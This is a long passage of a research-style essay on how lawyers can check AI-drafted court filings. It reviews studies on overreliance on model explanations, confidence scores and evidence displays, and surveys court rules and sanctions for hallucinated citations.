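A claim list contains both kinds of claim. The date on Gullwing's notice to Ms. Teasel appears in one place, but the court's holding in Bramble may depend on a rule on one page, an exception three pages later, and a closing paragraph that limits the decision to residential leases. The software in the experiment chose passages by searching for the words of the answer. A search like that would find the sentence about 30 days but could easily miss an exception worded differently.

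If the software opens the document with the relevant passage marked, the reviewer can see both the passage and its context. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that marks the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. Among 92 users, accuracy rose from 65 percent to 77 percent, while the average time fell from 73 seconds to 67. Users confirmed correct answers faster and spent about as long as before on incorrect ones, as a busy reviewer should.

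The order of the evidence can matter too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants who received sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, judged 94 percent of claims correctly and read 2.5 sentences on average. Those who received a set selected by a model judged 74 percent correctly and read 3.9. Putting the best passage first is an easy improvement to a claim list. But the method works by letting people stop early, and a lawyer who stops at the first sentence that fits may miss an exception in a later one.

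### Explanations, links and contradictions

An explanation makes people more likely to agree with a model, whether or not the model is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people eight obscure yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

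| What came with Theta's answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

The scores are low because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Links helped when Theta was wrong, but adding an explanation to them removed most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links and ignored them. Careful people are probably more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. Still, displaying the opinion's words in the row will reach reviewers who would never click a link to them.

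Three of the twelve false explanations contradicted themselves by accident. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People were right 30 percent of the time when a false explanation contradicted itself and 17 percent when it was consistent. Those three questions may just have been easier, but the result fits what one would expect. If a draft gives eleven days and the dates in the file are nine days apart, the row in the claim list should therefore show both numbers side by side.

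*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI checker's output helped people judge claims. The Google DeepMind model searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of online workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. One group worked without the model, and the others saw different parts of its output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right about 60 percent of the time.

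Without help, people were right about 69 percent of the time. Search results and quotations raised this to 73 percent, and no other display significantly improved on working alone. The group shown quotations didn't see the model's verdict. The quotations raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when that verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86 percent when the model was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

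In a later round, workers from the same pool had become much better at the task, and quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A litigator who reads opinions every day may be more like these practiced workers than the beginners. If so, preselected passages would mostly save her time, and seeing the model's verdict could still make her less accurate.

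### Confidence scores and highlighting

Showing a confidence score does not always stop reviewers from accepting a model's mistakes. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw a verdict with a score showed overreliance, meaning that they accepted the model's output when it was wrong. Those who saw only the verdict did not do so to a statistically significant degree. The model was fairly well calibrated, the researchers told participants what the score meant, and the display labeled the model's confidence as low on these 280 sentences.

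The same scores were useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The researchers accepted the model's rating wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and used people's majority vote for the rest. Accuracy over the whole set was then 89.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone. Giving those people quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

Confidence scores are useful to a reviewer only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini's confidence to divide work between people and the model on a mix of tasks, including long documents and expert-level science questions. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model had similar confidence in its right and wrong answers. A legal team could use confidence scores to decide which rows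 to read first, after checking that low scores go with more errors in its own drafts, but someone would still have to confirm the other rows.

Highlighting is meant to show which parts of a sentence are doubtful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The questions required no legal knowledge. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, then answered again. One group saw the advice with its less probable words marked in red or pink. Another saw the advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

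| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only hinted at | 58% | 63% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting and hinting made people more skeptical of wrong advice. They also seemed to make people more skeptical of correct advice, though that effect could be due to chance. Both took significantly longer to read. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. In a second task, guessing how many beans were in a jar, none of the interventions significantly improved this balance.

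Highlighting words that the model gave a low probability can mislead the reviewer, partly because a word's probability isn't the probability that the statement is true. A model might split its probability between "held" and "ruled," which would put a red mark on a harmless word, and then give a high probability to the wrong number of days. Highlighting the differences between a quotation and its source is much safer, because the reviewer can see those differences for herself.

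The reminder's success may not carry over to daily work, since people learn to ignore a sentence they see on every screen. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Warnings about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, but there is less evidence on them. So "No one has run a citator on this case" would probably be a better note for a row than "AI can make mistakes."

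### Arguments for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people are misled less often when they see explanations for both sides of a claim instead of one. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and 80 online workers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. The table separates the claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

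| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing both arguments largely eliminated the overreliance, but also much of the help people had received from correct explanations. Overall, they did no better than people who read the passages. Many compared how convincing the two arguments sounded, which is a poor test when a model has to argue for something false. One claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. He was fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the error and attributed it to Wikipedia.

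The model was GPT-3.5 and each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures don't matter much. More recent tests were no more encouraging. Jain and colleagues showed one group two complete sets of reasoning with opposite verdicts, and that group was about as accurate as people working alone. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. When the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28 percent to 38 percent, about the same as the model's own. They improved a great deal on questions the model got right but showed no significant gain on those it got wrong.

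For a claim about a court's holding, the software could instead show the passage in the opinion that counts most strongly against the claim beside the one that supports it. The reviewer would then compare two passages the court wrote. None of these experiments tested this approach, and a model could still miss the important passage.

### Judging before seeing the model's view

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With AI, a person might have to record a decision before seeing the model's suggestion, or wait for the suggestion to appear.

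Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs like these reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. Participants made nutrition decisions with suggestions from a simulated AI. They tended to like the more effective designs less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so in a law firm, the reviewers who most need such a step may gain the least from it.

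People may abandon a judgment even after recording it. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing GPT-4o's advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. But when plain advice was wrong and differed from their answer, people still switched to it 56 percent of the time. They could consult only the question and the advice. A reviewer with the opinion open has a better reason to keep her answer.

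A milder version of the idea is to show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that does this, built after an earlier test in which people tended to fixate on the model's answer. Six people with food-science experience used the system, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether this helped them catch more errors. Users also couldn't check information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that applies to any display of evidence.

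A claim list has to show the claim, but it can hide a second model's opinion until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If the reviewer and the second model disagree, the claim gets another look. For the most important claims, the software could open Bramble, ask how many days a landlord must allow, and reveal that the draft says 30 only after the reviewer answers. The reviewer would then have to find the number instead of recognizing it. This would take too long for 200 claims, but it might be reasonable for the five that decide the motion.

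### When more evidence changes little

Showing reviewers the evidence beside a model's explanation doesn't necessarily stop the explanation from misleading them. Si and colleagues gave another group both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's one-sided explanation. This group took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for passages alone and 1.0 for the explanation alone, so they evidently read the passages. But they were no more accurate than people who had only the passages. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43 percent, compared with 54 percent for passages alone, though in groups this small the difference could be chance.

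PaperTrail, a system for checking a model's answers about scientific papers, is the closest thing to a claim list in these experiments. It splits the answer and the papers into claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that are missing from the answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit model-written drafts about Mars exploration, once with this system and once with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

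With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but they kept about as much of its text. On a scale where 1 means no changes, their edited drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. They had about 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and one researcher complained of nested windows that showed "only a line or two at a time."

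Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. PaperTrail made people more skeptical without measurably changing how much they relied on the model. But the measure of reliance counted the words they changed, not whether they corrected the errors. Correcting "14 days" to "30 days" would barely affect the score, even if the correction were crucial to the brief. The ordinary interface also displayed source text, so the experiment didn't test whether showing evidence helps. It suggests that a more detailed display won't do much for people who are short of time and free to ignore it. A claim list at least requires a decision on every row, although a hurried reviewer could still mark 200 claims "confirmed" without checking them.

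### A display for a legal claim list

These results support showing different things for different kinds of claim, and keeping the model's opinion out of sight at first.

| Kind of claim | Before the reviewer decides | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A date, amount or name | The passage from the record, with any mismatch marked | Nothing more |
| A quotation | The closest passage in the opinion, with every difference marked | Nothing more |
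| What a case held | The full opinion, open at the most relevant passage, and any passage that seems to limit it | A second model's view, if it disagrees |
| A legal judgment | The documents and authorities it depends on | The model's best argument against it |

The evidence best supports withholding a model's verdict and reasoning until the reviewer has decided. In three experiments with different models and materials (Irons et al.; Si et al.; Jain et al.), people did worse on the items the model got wrong when they saw its argument for the wrong answer. However, the participants were not lawyers, and the harm depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model almost never made a mistake, hiding its view could cause more errors than it prevented.

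Good evidence also supports putting the source's own words in the row, where reviewers will see them without clicking. Opening the full opinion for holdings has weaker support, from an exploratory result and the small but encouraging test of marked web pages. It would be sensible even without that evidence, because the software can miss an exception.

The case for leaving out confidence scores is moderately strong, and there is little reason so far to highlight uncertain words. Based on the research on cognitive forcing, it is a reasonable guess that showing reviewers a second model's view after they decide would help, but none of these experiments tested this on legal claims. A firm could test it by showing the second view on half of its lists, planting a few known errors in all of them, and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each half.

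## What do courts require of the person who signs?

After someone has decided on every row of the claim list, a lawyer still has to sign the motion. Her signature covers the whole document, including any claim the list missed. In federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what she vouches for by signing. The rule applies whether she wrote the motion, took it from a colleague or generated it with a model.

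### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, at least one lawyer must sign every motion by name, and people without a lawyer sign for themselves. By presenting the motion to the court, the signer certifies four things:

1. She isn't filing it for an improper purpose, such as to cause delay.
2. Existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
3. Evidence supports its factual claims, or probably will after more investigation, in which case the motion must identify those claims.
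4. Its denials of the other side's factual claims have a reasonable basis too.

She certifies all this to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," so her signature doesn't guarantee that every claim is true. If the tenant's lawyer reads Bramble, the case on the 30-day notice, and adopts a defensible reading that the judge rejects, she hasn't violated the rule. But if Bramble doesn't exist, her sincere belief that it does usually won't protect her, because the test is what a competent lawyer would have done. Castel wrote in Mata that a fake opinion is not "existing law."

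What counts as reasonable depends partly on the signer's situation. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 mentioned how much time she had, whether she had to rely on her client for the facts, and whether she depended on another lawyer. These factors can excuse her for not checking some facts. If, the day before a deadline, her client tells her when the landlord learned of the sublease, she may have to take the client's word for now. She has much less excuse for not checking the law, since anyone with a legal database can open a cited case in a minute or two. In Park v. Kim (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to confirm that the authorities they rely on exist and are valid by reading them.

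The signer can get help with the checking, but the duty stays with her. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court reasoned that she can't delegate that duty to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because her signature represents that she has applied her own judgment. A model is even less suitable, since it has no license to lose and a judge can't fine it. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a nearly identical rule. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) applied it to a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI, writing that lawyers can't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program."

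### How much checking a task needs

Lawyers also use AI models for work that never reaches a court. The American Bar Association, the largest organization of American lawyers, addressed both kinds of work in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion interprets the association's model ethics rules. It isn't binding, but most states base their own binding rules on those model rules.

The opinion concludes that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Its main example is a lawyer who uses a model to summarize many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and finding its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. She may also need to check less if the tool was built for legal work, or if she is only using it to generate ideas.

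The contract example is sensible, but a small test proves less than a lawyer might think. If she reads 20 contracts to check their summaries, a tool that gets 14 percent of its summaries wrong would still show no errors about one time in 20.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting AI-assisted work to a court, a lawyer must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including omitted controlling authority and misleading arguments. Confirming every row of a claim list is therefore not enough to meet this standard.

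### What judges accept as checking

In July 2026 a California appeals court ruled in Del Biaggio v. Bansen that a lawyer can't leave the checking of AI-generated citations to a paralegal. A lawyer named Floyd had added AI-generated quotations to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial, and some of them were fictitious. He expected his paralegal to verify them, but she believed he had already done so. Reason magazine published long extracts from the decision.

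Floyd blamed a communication error. The court said his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because the State Bar guidance he claimed to follow requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing. He had never intended to read the added cases himself or have another lawyer read them. The judges also thought he should have been suspicious, because the quotations matched exactly what he wanted to argue and one supposedly came from the state's highest court 26 years earlier, yet he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. After the other side pointed out the problem, he took more than three months to withdraw the misstatements. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

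In California, a paralegal can still do much of the work on a claim list, such as looking up citations and comparing quotations, but a lawyer has to review the results and read the cases. It is less clear whether that lawyer must be the signer. The court criticized Floyd for planning no review by any lawyer, which suggests that another lawyer could do some of the review. But it also referred to his obligation to review "personally" the main authority his argument relied on. A cautious signer would read the main cases herself and leave only the less important ones to a colleague.

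In the Delaware case Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer corrected fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks. Among the errors that remained, the lawyer still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries, people who must act on behalf of others, almost always align with those of the entities they serve. Will pointed out that Perconti does not contain that idea and instead concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

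A program could have caught the original error by searching Perconti for the quoted words. Once the quotation marks were gone, a program had no exact words to search for, and only someone who read the case would notice that it was about something else. So when a reviewer rejects a quotation, the claim list needs a new row for whatever replaces it.

According to Brinsa, the lawyer had given the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He also complained that the other side had not discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that the requirement to confer exists to settle disputes, and that false citations leave nothing to negotiate. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that she fined him in November 2026 but did not penalize his firm. Delaware's rule, like the federal rule since 1993, makes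 a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

A lawyer who receives a brief late is still responsible for it, though the penalty may be lighter. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

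Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In 2026, England's High Court dealt with a prosecutor who had cited an invented case. In the United States, Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and misstated what several cases held. When the court ordered an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by accident and didn't mention AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor in that explanation, a finding he could have avoided by admitting the original carelessness.

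### Four new rules

Several courts wrote rules for AI-assisted filings in 2026. Under Florida's amended Rule 2.515, effective June 15, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). New York's Part 161, in force since June 1, reinforces lawyers' existing duty to review AI-assisted work. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* summarizes a requirement that Connecticut state judges announced in June.

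The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other western and central states, adopted the most detailed of the four rules and is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. The judges approved it on November 20, and the court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page lists January 1, 2027, as its effective date. The table's account of this rule is based on РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency that draws on the court's materials.

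| Rule | Who must comply | What they must check | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Everyone who signs, with or without a lawyer | That authorities exist and the citations are accurate | Reprimand, contempt, striking the filing, dismissal, costs and legal fees |
| New York Part 161 | Lawyers | AI-assisted work, to keep out fabricated authorities | New York's existing penalties for frivolous conduct |
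| Connecticut | Lawyers and people representing themselves | Citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Penalties up to loss of the case |
| Tenth Circuit | Lawyers and people representing themselves | That authorities exist, quotations and citations are accurate, decisions support the arguments, and the record supports the facts | Loss of the affected argument, striking the filing, dismissing the appeal or upholding the decision under appeal, fines, the other side's costs, and professional discipline |

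The wording could matter in a case like Leiske. If "accurately cited" means only that the name, volume and page are right, a lawyer could argue that the corrected brief met Florida's new standard, because Perconti is a real decision. A judge might well read the phrase more broadly, and Florida lawyers have other duties not to misstate the law. The Tenth Circuit avoided this argument by separately requiring that cited decisions support the points they are cited for.

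The Tenth Circuit's sanctions can also hurt a client who did nothing wrong. If the tenant loses her appeal because her lawyer cited an invented case, she may lose her apartment too. Rule 11 protects clients more in one respect, because it bars a judge from fining a represented client for the lawyer's unsupported legal arguments. A lost appeal may deter lawyers more than a fine does, because the client can sue for malpractice, but a suit does little to help a tenant who has already moved out.

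Whether signers must disclose that they used AI varies by court and judge. Florida doesn't require it, and its supreme court adopted the amendment mainly to replace local orders that did. New York's statewide rule doesn't require disclosure either, but many judges in Manhattan do. National Law Review reports that these judges most often require lawyers to certify that they either used no AI or reviewed its output for accuracy. Many also want to know which program the lawyer used and which parts of the document it generated. A New York lawyer therefore has to check the assigned judge's rules as well as Part 161.

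The Tenth Circuit does not ban AI. Under the September proposal, as InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) described it, filers who prepared a document with AI would certify that a person had reviewed it. If the final version works the same way, a lawyer who includes the certificate also discloses that she used AI.

Some judges require much more. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires a certificate in every filing in Wang's federal court in Colorado, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed all the language it drafted, including any that someone later edited. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the lawyer can file a corrected version.

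Her order allows review by the filer "or another human," so a paralegal could do it. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires the reviewer to be someone responsible for the document. California's guidance requires a lawyer. A firm that works in all three places would do best to follow California's standard everywhere, since a lawyer's review should satisfy the other two.

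The Oklahoma rule also defines generative AI broadly, as any AI that generates "content or data" in response to a user's prompt or query. This might include the summary at the top of a web search. Checking every authority in a filing is easier than working out which ones involved an AI tool, which is a good argument for covering them all, as Florida does.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered a special certificate before any of these courts did. The proposed rule, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that they had reviewed all the text it generated, including citations and legal analysis. Lawyers objected that existing rules already dealt with the problem, and the court dropped the proposal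 in 2024.

Critics of special AI certificates had a good argument. Courts punished the lawyers in Mata, Leiske and Del Biaggio without a special AI rule, because a lawyer who files a false statement of law breaches the same duties whoever or whatever wrote it. Different certificates for different judges also create work for careful lawyers, who would have checked their citations anyway. A lawyer who would sign a brief without reading the cases it cites would probably also sign a certificate without checking them.

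At least one critic had the opposite complaint. In an email about the proposal published by Courthouse News (2024), Gary Sasso, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, wrote, "This doesn't go far enough. Not even close." He pointed out that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and then ask a first-year associate to check that the cases existed and that the brief described them correctly. That lawyer could honestly certify the brief's accuracy even though nobody had thought about which arguments to make.

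The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings. InternetUA reports that Wolpert justified a new rule by saying the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had properly checked. Only a few people commented this time, according to РАПСИ.

An appeals court also has a technical reason to adopt a specific rule. Rule 11 spells out what a signature certifies in federal trial courts. The federal appellate rules require someone to sign each brief but don't spell out what that signature certifies. A specific rule closes this gap, though the gap is small because appeals courts can already punish frivolous appeals and discipline lawyers.

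The best argument for a special rule is probably that it helps people without lawyers. A tenant who represents herself is unlikely to know what "warranted by existing law" requires. But she can use a free database to follow at least the first part of an instruction like "Check that every case exists and says what you claim." Lawyers need the reminder less. For them, the main benefit of a statewide rule may be that it replaces a dozen different certificates with one.

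### Certificates and evidence of checking

A certificate is a person's statement that checking took place. One of Wang's sample certificates includes the sentence "All cited authority was manually reviewed by counsel of record," which a lawyer could paste into every filing. A judge who reads it learns about as much as the tenant's lawyer learned from "All citations verified" at the foot of the model's draft. The important difference is that the judge can punish the lawyer for a false certificate, which gives the lawyer a reason to check but doesn't show that she did.

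When Will wanted to know what had happened in Leiske, she asked for much more than a signature. She ordered the lawyer to explain under oath:

- who had entered the prompts, when, and how the output got into the brief
- what instructions the paralegals had received and which research tools they had used
- whether any attorney had checked the text of the cited cases
- whether the paralegals' corrections had made it into the final version
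- why the corrected brief kept the false propositions, and whether he had read the opinions before filing it

She also asked the firm for its AI policies and how it had communicated them to the people involved. Most lawyers would struggle to answer these questions from memory six months after filing a brief. A claim list with a name, date, source and decision in each row would show who checked what, but not how the prompts had shaped the brief, so the firm would need to keep the prompts too.

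A row-by-row record isn't conclusive, because someone can mark 200 rows "confirmed" without reading anything, just as someone can sign a certificate without reading. But a false row is easier to expose than a false certificate. If a reviewer recorded on January 20 that Perconti supports a certain proposition, anyone can read Perconti and judge whether a careful reader could have reached that conclusion. The database's log might also show whether anyone at the firm opened the case that day. National Law Review recommends that lawyers consider keeping a record of their verification when they use AI, although New York's rule doesn't require one.

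### Have sanctions worked?

Rodriguez reviewed federal cases in which lawyers had relied on hallucinated authorities and found that judges treated similar conduct very differently. Some imposed no sanction on lawyers who hadn't known that their cases were fake. Others ordered training, referred lawyers to disciplinary bodies or removed them from the case. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. The number of such cases kept growing, which Rodriguez takes as a sign that the penalties are too weak.

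More recent figures complicate this conclusion. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports Damien Charlotin's finding that cases declined in 2026. The quarterly count fell by about 19 percent between the start of the year and the third quarter. The total in Charlotin's database is still higher than ever because it includes every past case.

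Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. Rodriguez's article came out in August 2026, but he last consulted the database in December 2025, before this decline. The Fifth Circuit said in February 2026 that the problem showed no sign of abating, which was also too early to reflect the decline. Rodriguez studied only lawyers in federal court, while Charlotin also counts people representing themselves and covers courts around the world, so the trend among American lawyers could differ from the overall trend.

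Even the recent decline partly reflects older filings, because rulings come months after filings. In Leiske, the lawyer filed the brief in January and Will imposed the sanction in November. Some of the third quarter's rulings therefore concern briefs that lawyers wrote with older models in 2025.

A rising count also doesn't prove that sanctions had no effect. If the number of AI-assisted briefs triples while the number of sanctioned briefs doubles, the risk per brief has fallen by a third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and greater awareness of hallucination. Publicity about sanctions must have contributed to that awareness, since most lawyers have heard of the problem through cases like Mata. But better models might have produced the whole decline, and nobody has separated the two effects.

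Rodriguez is on firmer ground about incentives. Skipping the check saves a lawyer money if

*s* > *p* × *F*,

where *s* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that an unchecked brief leads to a sanction, and *F* is what the sanction costs the lawyer. Suppose checking a brief costs $900 and one unchecked brief in 20 leads to a sanction. Skipping then pays unless the sanction costs more than $18,000, which is more than twice the largest fine Rodriguez found. These numbers are invented, and *F* should include lost clients and an embarrassing search result for the lawyer's name. Still, a $1,500 fine by itself is unlikely to change the calculation.

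Courts can raise *F*, as a federal judge in Mississippi did after finding hallucinated citations in filings from both sides of a lawsuit. The judge sanctioned all four lawyers, canceled their trial and barred two of them from the court for two years, according to National Law Review. Courts and opponents can also raise *p* by running every citation through a lookup tool. If these lookups doubled the chance of a sanction to one in 10, the break-even cost would drop to $9,000. They would do little to catch misdescriptions of real cases, so lawyers who skip only that part of the checking would face much the same risk as before.

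Rodriguez proposes four changes to Rule 11. The simplest is to clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. Another would make it easier for judges to impose sanctions on their own initiative. Some courts require proof of bad faith when the judge rather than the opponent initiates sanctions, so a lawyer who was honest but careless can avoid them. Since so many of these cases result from carelessness, this change would probably matter most. He would also give judges more freedom to compensate the other side for the time it spent looking for cases that don't exist.

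His remaining proposal is harder to assess. Under the current rule, a party that wants sanctions must first show its motion to the opposing lawyer and wait 21 days, during which that lawyer can withdraw the false material without penalty. Rodriguez would end this protection for hallucinations. That would stop lawyers from relying on their opponents to check citations for free. But it would also remove a reason to correct errors quickly, and Floyd's three-month delay suggests that lawyers need one. A judge could get some of both benefits by making a lawyer who corrects promptly pay only for the other side's wasted time.

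Tougher penalties work best on lawyers who know that nobody has checked the brief. Floyd thought his paralegal would check his, and the lawyer in Leiske had assigned the job to two people. A larger fine might have persuaded either of them to set up a better procedure beforehand, but it couldn't have shown Floyd, on the day he filed, that his paralegal had misunderstood him. He could have learned that from a claim list with blank decisions beside the new quotations.

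## How often do human reviewers miss errors, and why?

Floyd would have known from a blank decision that nobody had checked his quotations. A filled-in decision is less informative, because reviewers often read a false statement and accept it. The clearest measurement of this among professionals comes from medicine, where more than 100 American health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' messages. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies.

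As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 practicing primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

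In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts and missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty ones. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, some physicians must have edited a draft and left the error in it. So a supervisor who sees tracked changes in a brief can't assume the person who made them checked the citations.

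The study was small, and no real patient depended on the replies. The physicians also read each draft as a whole, so the result applies more to ordinary proofreading than to confirming claims one at a time. But two of the errors have close legal equivalents. Outdated vaccine advice resembles a citation to an overruled case, and the ketoacidosis reply, which only five physicians flagged, resembles a motion that omits the clause that defeats it.

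### What we know about lawyers

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI-drafted briefs and counted how many of them practicing lawyers caught. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, looked at what New York's courts and bar associations ask of lawyers who use AI and the evidence available to help them. He found studies of how often particular legal tools fail, but none of how likely a person is to catch the failure. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. It left open whether professional experience protects practicing advocates.

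Court records don't show how often reviewers miss errors. Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but nobody knows how many more fabrications lawyers removed before filing. The records do show that several readers in a row can miss the same error. In an appeal described in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), neither the lawyer who filed the invented cases nor the trial judge caught them. The judge's order relied on those cases, and a higher court later vacated it.

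*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which used debt collection cases from Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the company's papers meet the legal requirements. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each checked 12 cases against seven requirements. Some worked alone, and others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted the filings.

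Based on the published rates, students working alone caught 67 of the 89 defects (75 percent), while those with the assistant caught 75 (84 percent). About two thirds of the rejections by students working alone were false alarms, compared with about half for students with the assistant. The defects came from the companies' own filings, so the experiment doesn't show how well students catch hallucinations. The software also recorded any question a student hadn't answered after ten minutes as "satisfied," which would count some unfinished reviews as misses.

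The students did far better than Biro's physicians. Having a specific question to answer about each requirement may explain part of the difference, but the tasks are too different to tell how much.

### Following the machine

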